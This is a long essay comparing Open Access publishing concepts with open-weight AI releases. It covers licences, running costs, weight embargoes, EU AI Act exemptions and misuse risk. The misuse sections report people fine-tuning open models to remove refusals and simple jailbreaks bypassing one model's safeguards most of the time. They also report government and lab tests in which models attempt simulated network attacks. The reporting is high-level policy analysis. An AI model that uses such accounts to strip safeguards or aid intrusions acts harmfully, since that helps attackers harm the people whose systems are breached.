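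Treating openness as a spectrum makes open-washing easier, because any company that releases anything can claim to be somewhere on it. Nobel and colleagues' "open spectrum AI", for example, covers both OLMo and Llama.

The European index ranks BLOOM third. The Open Source Initiative's volunteers thought it would probably pass if its licence changed. *The Model Openness Framework* calls it "source-available" because its licence restricts what people may do with it. All three largely agree that BLOOM is unusually complete and that its licence forbids some uses, but they disagree about whether its completeness can make up for those restrictions.

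Releasing more components probably can't make up for a restrictive licence, at least for a user whom the licence shuts out. Published training data is no use to a company that isn't allowed to run the model. It therefore makes sense to assess permission by asking a yes-or-no question about each intended use. A missing component, by contrast, prevents some activities and leaves others unaffected. Because the framework separates openness from completeness, it handles both cases better than a single threshold or a single score would.

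Suber faced the same choice in 2008 and kept the strict definition of Open Access while adding names for narrower cases. The G7 labels are much the same, in that "open source AI" keeps a demanding meaning and models that fall short have other names. The Open Source Initiative helped write the G7 text even though the text treats openness as a spectrum. This is consistent if "open source" has a strict cutoff and "open" is the general word, but the essay on degrees applied the cutoff to "openness" as well.

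This case differs from Suber's in two ways. Suber had given up trying to stop people from using "open access" loosely, while the initiative still tells companies that they are wrong to call Llama open source. His terms also nested, because every libre article is also gratis, but the parts of a model do not. Under the G7 labels, BLOOM would be Weights Available AI, the same as Llama 4, and the label would not show that BLOOM is among the best-documented models. A developer that published its data and training code but not its weights would get no label. A list of the released parts is therefore more useful than a name for describing how complete a release is.

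### What researchers can do without the data

Researchers have done a great deal with weights alone. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights, and more than 130 that used closed models. It sorted what the researchers did into eight kinds of use:

| Need for weights | Kinds of use | Examples |
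|---|---|---|
| Essential | Five | Continuing a model's training to widen its knowledge, compressing it, combining it with other models, measuring how it runs on particular hardware |
| Usually needed | Two | Adapting a model to a task, examining its internal workings |
| Not needed | One | Sending it questions and studying the answers |

Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing with them except send queries. Nearly 90% of the papers that used model weights had an author at an academic institution, and about half had one at a company, though CSET cautions that academics publish more.

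Hundreds of researchers have modified models without data information or training code, which casts doubt on the part of the Open Source AI Definition that makes access to both a precondition for modifying a system. The requirement is easier to justify for studying how a system became what it is.

CSET's sample cannot show how much the missing training data matters, because it includes only papers that needed weights. A researcher who needed training data that no developer had published would have written a different paper or none. The case for releasing data has to rest on what particular research questions require, which is the approach Michaelov and colleagues take.

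They give an example of research that needs only a model's weights. A camper who has forgotten her pillow stuffs an old sweater with something, and the model must predict what. A model with some grasp of the physical world should assign "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if it ranks another word first. With the weights, a researcher can read off both probabilities. Asking a closed model to state them doesn't help, because it cannot look them up.

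A researcher needs the training data to interpret a model's test score. If the test questions were in the data, the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out, and she can't correct for this without knowing how many questions were included. She can write new questions, but then she can't compare her results with those from the old ones.

A description of the data will not solve this. If she knows that a developer trained on public web pages from certain years, she can infer that the questions might be in there, but she would have to search the actual text to check. A model can therefore satisfy the Open Source AI Definition and still leave unsolved one of the most common problems in testing, which Class I of *The Model Openness Framework* would solve.

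Researchers can need even more material to trace where a behaviour comes from. To find out which documents taught a model a false fact, they may need the training data, the weights saved at earlier stages, and the gradients, which are the adjustments the training algorithm calculated. Michaelov and colleagues add that several training runs of the same model, each from a different random start, support firmer conclusions. Very few developers publish multiple runs.

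Public data also lets outsiders find problems that the developer missed. Nobel and colleagues mention an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset for training image generators. Publishing the dataset may also have made the images easier to obtain, which is a reason to check data before releasing it and why some developers will prefer not to release it at all.

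Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples of the most open models, which come with their data, training code and intermediate weights. None of them competes with the leading models. A researcher who wants to explain a leading model's behavior must often study it in one of these smaller models and hope that the explanation also holds for the leading model.

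## Practical access: price, computing power and delay

A complete release under a permissive licence is of little use to someone who can't run the model. Gratis release gives nearly full access to an article, because a reader needs only a screen and an internet connection. Running a model also takes a computer with enough memory to hold it, which may be a good desktop or a machine that rents for $76 an hour.

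### What a free model costs to run

A model's weights have to stay in memory while it runs. Their size is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Two bytes is common, and quantising can cut this to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the total memory needed at about 20% more than the weights alone.

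The table applies this to Kimi K3 and to the small version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. The prices are the standard hourly rates in Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*. Nebius rents out GPUs, the chips that run most large models.

| | Qwen, 27 billion parameters | The same, quantised | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes per parameter | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weights | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1,400 GB |
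| With 20% more | 65 GB | 16 GB | 1,680 GB |
| Smallest practical hardware | One H100 GPU | A desktop with a good graphics card | Eight B300 GPUs |
| Rent per hour | $4.50 | None | $76 |
| Rent per month, running all day | About $3,300 | None | About $55,000 |

K3's actual files are somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). This reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

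K3 needs at least eight B300s. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, says that K3 "can barely fit" on a machine with eight, and that the previous generation of chips requires at least 16. The hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a service with many users. At Nebius's rate, 64 B300s would cost $608 an hour, or over $5 million a year.

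A researcher who needs K3 for a ten-hour experiment would pay about $760, which many grants could cover. She might pay much less if she can tolerate interruptions, since Nebius offers spare B300s from $0.99 an hour. Cost is a much greater obstacle for a hospital that needs the model every day.

The cost of running a model can also rise after the download, unlike the cost of reading a saved article. On 1 October 2026 Nebius raised its B300 price from $7.85 an hour to $9.50, according to TMTPost's Chinese news brief *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. This raised the cost of renting the smallest machine for K3 from $63 an hour to $76, though Moonshot had changed nothing. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the market rate for a B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November. At that rate, the same machine would cost $87 an hour.

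Tan and colleagues call weights alone "inert" and usable only by "a small elite" with the money, computing power and engineers to run them. This is nearly true of K3 but exaggerated for a model that runs on a desktop. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers tend to release models with at least 70 billion parameters, while American developers tend to release smaller ones that people can run locally. Many users therefore have to choose between the most capable free model and one they can afford to run themselves.

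### Skill, software and language

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which lets somebody use it. They divide access into three parts:

- Resourcing is whether people can pay for the hardware, storage, electricity and staff.
- Technical usability is whether they can operate the model, given their skills and the tools and interfaces on offer.
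- Utility is whether the model does anything useful for them, which depends on its languages, on whether it handles images, and on how much text it can take in at once.

The technical usability of a released model can depend heavily on people other than its developer, as it did with Kimi K3. Because of K3's unusual design, vLLM's programmers had to rework how their software stores the model's intermediate results. They also had to write new code for its conversation format, which is also unusual. They began before Moonshot published the weights and had a working version on release day, though at first only as a ready-made package, because the software it depended on was too complicated to install separately. Support for a less famous model with an equally unusual design might take much longer to arrive.

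Solaiman and colleagues compared the utility of leading models of early 2025. Meta listed eight languages for Llama 3.1, while DeepSeek listed more than 70 for V3, including Swahili, which was not on Meta's list. A Kenyan clinic might therefore have been able to download Llama for free but found it no help to its patients.

Articles have similar barriers. Most people can't follow a paper on string theory, and someone who doesn't know English can't read much of the literature. Open Access advocates never considered an article less open for these reasons, and it would be odd to call a model closed because it is large or doesn't work in Swahili. A rule that did so would favour weak models over strong ones.

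A rule could reasonably require developers to state the smallest machine that will run the model. Northflank notes that Moonshot has not published a minimum for K3, so buyers have relied on estimates from companies that rent out GPUs.

### The case for hosted access

Most people probably don't need to run a large model themselves, because hosting companies download the weights, buy the chips and sell access by the token. Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3.

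A hospital that summarises 10,000 letters a month, sending 3,000 tokens for each and getting 500 back, would pay $90 for the input and $75 for the output, or $165 in total. Renting the smallest machine would cost about $55,000 a month. The hosted service is cheaper because thousands of customers share the hardware. The hospital would need to summarise over three million letters a month before renting became cheaper, and one machine might not be able to process that many.

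Hosting therefore removes the cost barrier for most purposes. But a hospital that chose an open model to keep patient records on its own servers would, if it used hosting, have to send those records to another company's servers. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, which develops open-weight models, compares closed models to renting and open ones to owning. By that comparison, most people who use K3 still rent it, though they can choose which company to rent it from.

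Tan and colleagues answer the hosting argument by pointing out that a host can withdraw a model or a developer can change its terms. Withdrawal is a smaller danger for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because another company can host it instead. Moonshot's licence weakens that protection. Interconnected calls its $20 million revenue threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A sizeable new host would therefore need Moonshot's agreement to replace one that had left.

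Public hosting could help the people whom commercial hosting serves badly. Tan and colleagues cite the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, which gives researchers access to open-weight models without needing their own machines. It is designed to let researchers examine and alter a model's internal workings, which commercial hosts seldom allow. Tan and colleagues add that very little research funding pays for running models, compared with training them.

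### Who pays for openness

Many Gold journals charge authors instead of readers. The fee is commonly a few thousand dollars, paid by the author or, more often, by her university or funder. A researcher without a grant can read the whole journal but may struggle to publish in it, unless the publisher waives the fee. Diamond journals avoid this problem because a university, scholarly society or other sponsor covers their costs.

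Model developers pay for the training themselves and charge nobody for the download. They resemble diamond journals in this, except that the money comes from chip sales, advertising, investors or a government instead of a scholarly society. But users of a large model still pay to run it, by the hour or by the token.

| Who pays | What the payment covers | What could end new releases |
|---|---|---|
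| Authors, through publication charges | One article | Funders stop paying the fees |
| Sponsors of diamond journals | A journal, for as long as they support it | The sponsor leaves |
| A company with another product to sell | Models that help to sell it | The company decides that a closed model earns more |
| Investors | Growth until the developer makes a profit | They want their money back |
| Public funds | Usually one training project | The grant ends |

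Nvidia's arrangement is probably the most durable of the commercial ones, because giving models away helps sell its chips. Meta can easily pay for models with its advertising revenue, but its advertising business doesn't depend on giving them away.

Moonshot has fewer resources to rely on. It raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026), people familiar with the talks said Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the three American companies would earn from hosting K3. The talks were at an early stage in August and could still have failed. If such deals succeed, the licence restriction that keeps K3 out of the G7's Open Weights category will also help pay for the next free model. Moonshot has found no equivalent of the publication charge that lets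 a Gold journal earn money and still use CC BY.

A shortage of computing power may have given Moonshot another reason to release K3's weights. Krywko reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it could not meet demand. Once the weights were public, other companies could use their own chips to serve the customers Moonshot had turned away.

The same shortage makes the next release less certain. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German report on two Chinese models, describes a new American rule that limits how much computing power data centres abroad can rent to Chinese firms. Insiders said Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, could be delayed until 2027, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of that year.

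When funding for open models runs out, the copies already downloaded stay free, as old Open Access articles do. An article from 2004 may still be the best account of its subject, but few people would now choose GPT-2, released in 2019, for practical work. Open Access to a back catalogue is therefore worth a great deal even if no new articles are added, while most of the value of open models depends on somebody paying to develop the next one.

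### Embargoes and late weights

Publishers were more willing to allow free copies in repositories when they could delay their release with an embargo. The delay gave libraries a reason to keep subscribing, since few researchers can wait a year for a paper in their field. Funders gradually stopped allowing embargoes. The European Union's main research programme permitted embargoes of up to six months, or twelve in the social sciences and humanities, until 2021, when its replacement required immediate access. In 2022, the White House told US federal agencies to eliminate embargoes by the end of 2025.

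Model developers often launch a hosted service first and publish the weights later. RedMonk thinks that the early delays were mostly for safety reviews, that recent ones are more likely to be commercial, and that the delays seem to be getting longer.

| Free copy | Usual delay |
|---|---|
| Articles under the NIH's 2008 policy | Up to 12 months |
| Articles under the current NIH policy and Plan S | None |
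| Weights from Chinese developers | 10–14 days |
| Weights from American developers | Often 100 days or more, if they appear at all |
| Weights from Meta | None for some early Llama models, 96 days for Llama 3.1, and no release at all for Llama 4 Behemoth |

RedMonk counts from the day a developer announces a model or makes it available, which can make a delay look longer than it was. The 96 days match the time between April 2024, when Meta described its largest Llama 3 model while still training it, and the model's release that July. The weights were unfinished for part of that time, so the delay was not an embargo in the publishing sense. Kimi K3's delay was an embargo, because customers were already paying for the model.

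Models go out of date much faster than articles, so a delay of 100 days is more serious than it sounds beside a year's embargo. RedMonk notes that before Meta had published the weights of Muse Glimmer, it announced a newer version, whose weights were also coming "soon". A twelve-month embargo on a leading model could easily outlast most of the demand for it.

An embargo was also more dependable than a developer's promise to release a model later. Under the NIH's 2008 policy, an author had to submit her manuscript to PubMed Central, a government archive, when the journal accepted it. The government therefore had a copy throughout the embargo and a deadline for releasing it. A model's developer normally keeps the only copy and can change its mind, as Meta did with Behemoth.

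### Whether a promised release is open

On 16 July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) called K3 "the world's largest open-weights model" in its headline. Nobody outside Moonshot AI could download the model for another eleven days. The company had put up a page on the Hub with a countdown and a button to request an email when the weights arrived, and 1,821 people were waiting shortly before the release.

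A rule that gives advantages to open models should not count a model as open while its release is only promised. Users still have only a hosted service, with none of the benefits that would justify the advantages. If a promise were enough, a developer could claim the advantages at launch, sell access to the model while it was competitive, and then cancel the release.

The "HowOpenIsIt?" guide is more lenient with journals and gives partial credit to those that make their articles free within six months. That makes sense because readers can check whether a journal made last year's articles free on time, while a single new model has no such record.

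The objection to a strict rule is that it would be clumsy for short delays. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights after ten days might have to prepare all the paperwork for a closed model and then discard most of it. To avoid this, it might hold back the hosted service until the weights were ready, which would delay public access to the model without releasing the weights any sooner.

A regulator could allow a short grace period if the developer deposits the final weights with an independent archive at launch, with instructions to publish them on a fixed date. Ten or fourteen days would cover the usual delay among Chinese developers. The developer could still sell the model in the meantime, but it could no longer cancel the release by doing nothing. With a delay of 100 days, the developer would gain three months of sales for a little paperwork, so the regulator could treat the model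 as closed until people can download it.

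## Misuse and irreversible release

The most serious objection to applying the Open Access vocabulary to AI models is that it brings in the assumption that wider access is good. The founders of Open Access wanted people to have more access, and their vocabulary measures how much they have. Nobody designing the "HowOpenIsIt?" grid had to consider whether a journal could be too open.

An article on a dangerous subject describes how somebody did something, but readers still need skill, equipment and materials to do it themselves. Model weights are closer to a working machine than to instructions, because the model supplies much of the skill.

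Permanence, which the Bethesda statement set out to guarantee, also looks different. Volunteers who repost deleted models keep the dangerous ones available too.

### What a developer gives up

| After release, can the owner... | Article | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| withdraw it? | Only by retraction, and copies remain | Yes | Only from its own page, and copies remain |
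| correct it? | By publishing a correction | Yes, for everyone at once | By publishing a new version, which users may ignore |
| see what people do with it? | No | To a large extent | No |
| cut off a user? | No | Yes | No |

In these respects, a downloadable model is more like an article than like a hosted model. But publishers seldom need the controls that developers of hosted models use constantly.

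Developers also lose control of the safeguards. They usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check its inputs and outputs. The filters are separate software, so people who run the model themselves can leave them out. The refusals are part of the weights, but further training can weaken or reverse them. Casper and colleagues report that people have adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and think developers can at best make this laborious.

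*Beyond the Binary* cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while retraining it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

Bengio and colleagues consider deleting a model from the main websites a significant barrier to casual misuse, but not to misuse by a determined person. They add that businesses which build on a model inherit its flaws, and its developer can't make them install a corrected version.

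### Why the licence matters so little

A licence can't replace these controls because it restrains only the people who obey it. Meta's licence for Llama forbids military use, but *Beyond the Binary* reports allegations that people used Llama for Chinese military purposes.

The G7's distinction between Weights Available AI and Open Weights AI makes no difference to misuse. It matters to a company building a product, but a fraudster gets equally usable files under either label. The distinction between gratis and libre makes no difference either, since someone who doesn't care about permission can use a model that has no licence at all.

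A restrictive licence may indirectly limit misuse. For example, Moonshot's agreements with companies that host Kimi K3 could require them to watch for abuse. A list of banned uses also gives a site like the Hub a clear reason to delete an adapted model. Neither measure affects a copy on a private machine.

Misuse depends more on whether people can run a model than on whether they have permission to. Few petty criminals can run a model that needs eight of the newest chips, unless a careless host runs it for them, but many people own a computer that can run a small model. A more complete release that includes the training data lets outsiders check whether the developer removed dangerous material, but *Beyond the Binary* warns that publishing data and code along with the weights gives attackers more to exploit.

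### How capable open-weight models are

Most of the recent evidence concerns hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The institute cares about the gap because it gives defenders who can use the best closed models some time to prepare.

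Later that month the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

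Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August. The security research firm Irregular ran it through 13 other simulated attacks, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was the strongest openly available model the firm had tested.

| Open-weight model | Test | Result | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Reached step 11 on average | Reached step 28.5 on average |
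| Kimi K3 | The same | Reached step 17 on average, and finished once in ten attempts | The best two finished six and seven times in ten |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular's 13 attacks | Completed three at least once | Did better |

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models on a broader index of hacking ability.

These simulations were easy in some ways. The 32-step network had no staff defending it, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route in that was put there deliberately. But the comparison with closed models may understate the risk from open-weight ones. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their capabilities, while a criminal using the public versions would have to get past those safeguards. An open-weight model that is six months behind could therefore already be more useful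 to a criminal.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in this result. However, the result fits what the two government institutes found with K3.

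Closed models have improved in the meantime. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planted route. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one could do the same by the middle of 2027. AISI does not claim that the gap will stay the same, and it had warned in July that open models might not match the latest advances.

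The evidence on biological weapons is older and more reassuring. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, these versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk. The margin may have been small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on one test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model.

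The best-documented harm can be done with much less capable models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also checked the technical reports for six image and video models commonly used for deepfakes, and four of the reports did not mention filtering the training data for safety.

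### Marginal risk

Bengio and colleagues define "marginal risk" as the extent to which a release raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Even a capable model may add little marginal risk if criminals can get the same help from a search engine or a rival's free model, and withholding its weights would then protect nobody.

How much GLM-5.3 adds depends on what it is compared with. It adds little to what the best closed models can do, but the developers of those models can monitor their use and ban users. It adds more compared with GLM-5.2. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines. The framework also notes that a comparison made on release day can't establish how much harm will follow, because people keep adapting the model.

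Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten successive releases each raise a risk by 5%, each may look acceptable, but together they raise it by 63%. The OECD's *AI openness* calls this the "boiling frog" effect and advises governments not to rely on marginal comparisons alone.

Some evidence from real attacks emerged in autumn 2026. In early November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI was helping people find software flaws much faster, but *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited flaws. Three weeks later the centre announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the speed, scale and low cost of these attacks largely to the spread of automated hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models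 or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

The centre added that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Open models may still increase risk, because risk also depends on how often people attack, and cheaper tools probably mean more attacks. On tasks that both models solved every time in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The centre did not say how many of the attackers used open models and how many used resold access to closed ones, so open models' contribution to the attacks is unknown.

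Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that their cyber risk had been exaggerated. In April, Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks by itself, and had given it only to selected defenders. By the time Lambert wrote, GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet little seemed to have changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous about it.

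His argument doesn't account for the months defenders had to prepare before GLM-5.3 arrived. Between April and August, the defenders who had Mythos used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3's mild effects are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers and defenders had received Mythos on the same day.

### Benefits to defenders and researchers

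Defenders can use open-weight models too. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. A small company without access to Mythos can search its own code with GLM-5.3. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticize the release, accept that defenders can benefit.

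Finding a security flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before it ships them to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could identify the flaws from the published fixes and build working attacks for about $1,000 in computing costs. A published fix can therefore help attackers before it protects users. Lambert points out that a flaw is only one part of an attack, since the attacker would still have to get Firefox users to visit a malicious website.

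Safety research benefits more clearly from open weights. AISI warns about open-weight models but also depends on them, because some of its research on the internals of models requires access to their weights. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. Withholding weights would hinder this kind of research, and a count of attacks doesn't include that harm.

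### What biologists tried to control

Scholarship has faced a version of this problem. The Bethesda statement let people reuse articles for "any responsible purpose", and a footnote left it to "community standards" rather than copyright law to enforce responsible use. That was reasonable for scientists, who have colleagues and reputations, but it would do little to stop an anonymous person from misusing a downloaded model. The condition also applied only to reuse, so anyone could still read the articles.

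A dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 went further. Laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

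The board wanted the missing details shared privately with researchers and health officials who had a good reason to see them. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or preventing leaks, and setting one up quickly proved too hard. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his manuscript abroad. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

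Everyone involved was arguing about whether to publish the methods at all, so it was irrelevant whether access would be Green or Gold. Leaving the papers behind a subscription would have protected nobody, since university libraries all over the world subscribed to both journals, and a non-commercial licence would have been even less useful.

Since then, American rules have mostly applied before researchers have anything to publish. Under a policy that took effect in May 2025, institutions with federal funding had to identify risky experiments in advance and agree on precautions, which could include limits on how they reported the results. President Trump ordered a replacement that same week and told agencies to suspend funding for the most dangerous experiments in the meantime. Separate rules govern who may keep the most dangerous pathogens, so anyone who wanted to repeat the work in the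 H5N1 papers would still have needed a virus and a suitable laboratory. The nearest equivalent for a model is computer chips, which people can rent by the hour.

The board's first proposal, to publish without the methods, does have a close parallel in AI, where a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models trained this way resisted harmful retraining ten times better than models with defences added afterwards. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of knowledge, and one attempt with gpt-oss failed. It may not suit hacking at all, because breaking into a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

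### Staged and restricted release

Staged release gives a model to a few people first and to larger groups later, so that the developer can watch for trouble before publishing the weights. Restricted release stops before the public gets a copy. *Beyond the Binary* proposes both. Most models would stay open, but those above a danger threshold would go only to verified researchers, much as dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank share sensitive health records. Other researchers could work with the model in a controlled environment without holding its weights.

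Restricted release resembles what the biosecurity board wanted in 2011, but it has a better chance of working. Health databases have since shown that institutions can check applicants routinely, and a hosted model lets people use a capability without receiving the weights. Distributing the weights is riskier, because a single recipient could make them public by leaking them.

Engineers have looked for intermediate options, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's server or encrypting it. Casper and colleagues find that outsiders may be able to reconstruct a hidden part. The kind of encryption needed can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, they report, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

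Few developers say they stage their releases for safety. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the reports for 16 well-known open-weight models, though some developers may have done it without saying so. GLM-5.3 is a recent exception. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says the model went first to trusted partners. The public had the weights within weeks, so defenders outside that group had little time to prepare.

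The commercial delay before the release of Kimi K3's weights unintentionally served as a stage in the release. The British and American institutes tested the hosted model and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They found that its safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking, but Moonshot still released the weights on schedule. Testing before release protects people only if someone is willing to postpone or cancel the release because of the results.

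If a developer deposits weights in an archive that must publish them on a fixed date, the developer can't cancel the release for safety reasons. The archive would therefore need the power to withhold a model when testers find a serious danger. Someone other than the developer should make that decision, because the developer could use safety as an excuse to keep selling a model that was supposed to become free.

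## What laws and governments ask for when they say "open"

Most AI laws treat downloadable models and hosted ones alike. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, identifies the European Union's AI Act as a notable exception. The Act excuses the providers of some open models from part of their paperwork. Elsewhere, governments have mostly used "open" in reports, plans and proposals, where it usually means only that the public can download the weights.

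### The exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for systems, such as chatbots, and for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

The current wording of Article 2(12) of the AI Act, given in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems "released under free and open-source licences" unless they are high-risk, involve a practice that Article 5 prohibits, or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50, which cover chatbots and systems that generate images or text. Most of the Act's obligations concern these three groups. A free and open-source program that sorts holiday photographs is exempt, for example, but hardly any of the obligations would have applied to it anyway. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) therefore concluded that the exception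 "ultimately has little practical effect".

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists three more exemptions, and the one that matters most to model developers is Article 53(2). The provider of a general-purpose model normally has four duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request;
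- give information about the model to companies that build it into their products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 53(2) removes the first two obligations for providers that qualify, and Article 54(6) lets those outside the EU operate without a representative inside it. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 53* is current to 27 July 2026.

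The drafters kept the other two duties because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* acknowledges, an open source release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data or about compliance with copyright. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to replicate the model.

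The exemption therefore depends on permission to reuse the model and on the release of a few of its parts, but not on the release of its training code or training data, or on an independent party holding a copy.

According to Recital 102, publishing the weights, architecture and usage information ensures "high levels of transparency and openness". That is optimistic about weights, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld call the most inscrutable component. An exempt developer can publish a model with a decent user guide and keep no record of its training and testing. The developer of a closed model must have that record ready for regulators, so regulators could know less about the open model than about the closed one. They can test the open model themselves, but that won't show how the developer filtered its data.

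### Which licences qualify

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which licences count as open. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission gives four examples of terms that lose the exemption:

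- limits to non-commercial or research use;
- bans on redistributing the model or its components;
- extra licensing once a user's customers exceed a certain number;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

The first would disqualify a model under CC BY-NC, which Suber counted as libre. The third disqualifies Llama 4, and the fourth probably disqualifies Kimi K3.

The guidelines are less clear about bans on harmful uses. One paragraph allows only those restrictions on use that ensure attribution and distribution on the same or comparable terms. A later paragraph permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. BLOOM's licence might pass under the later paragraph, although BLOOM would get the G7's lowest label. DeepSeek V3's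 ban on "inappropriate content" is probably too vague to pass.

The model must also be free of charge in a broad sense. The Commission counts it as monetisation when a provider charges for commercial use, makes users buy support, or collects personal data for anything except security. Providers may still sell optional extras, including "premium versions of the model with advanced features". OpenAI can sell GPT-5 and still claim the exemption for gpt-oss, because nothing in the Act requires a company to openly release the model it sells.

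How people get the model hardly matters. The European Commission's *Recital 103* accepts different channels and adds that using an open repository is not in itself monetisation. The Commission makes an odd exception when a provider offers a model only on its own website and shows visitors paid advertisements, which it treats as monetisation. The same files on the Hugging Face Hub could qualify. This is the closest the Act comes to preferring Green to Gold, but the exception is meant to catch a hidden price and does nothing to preserve the model.

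### Large models and the 2026 amendments

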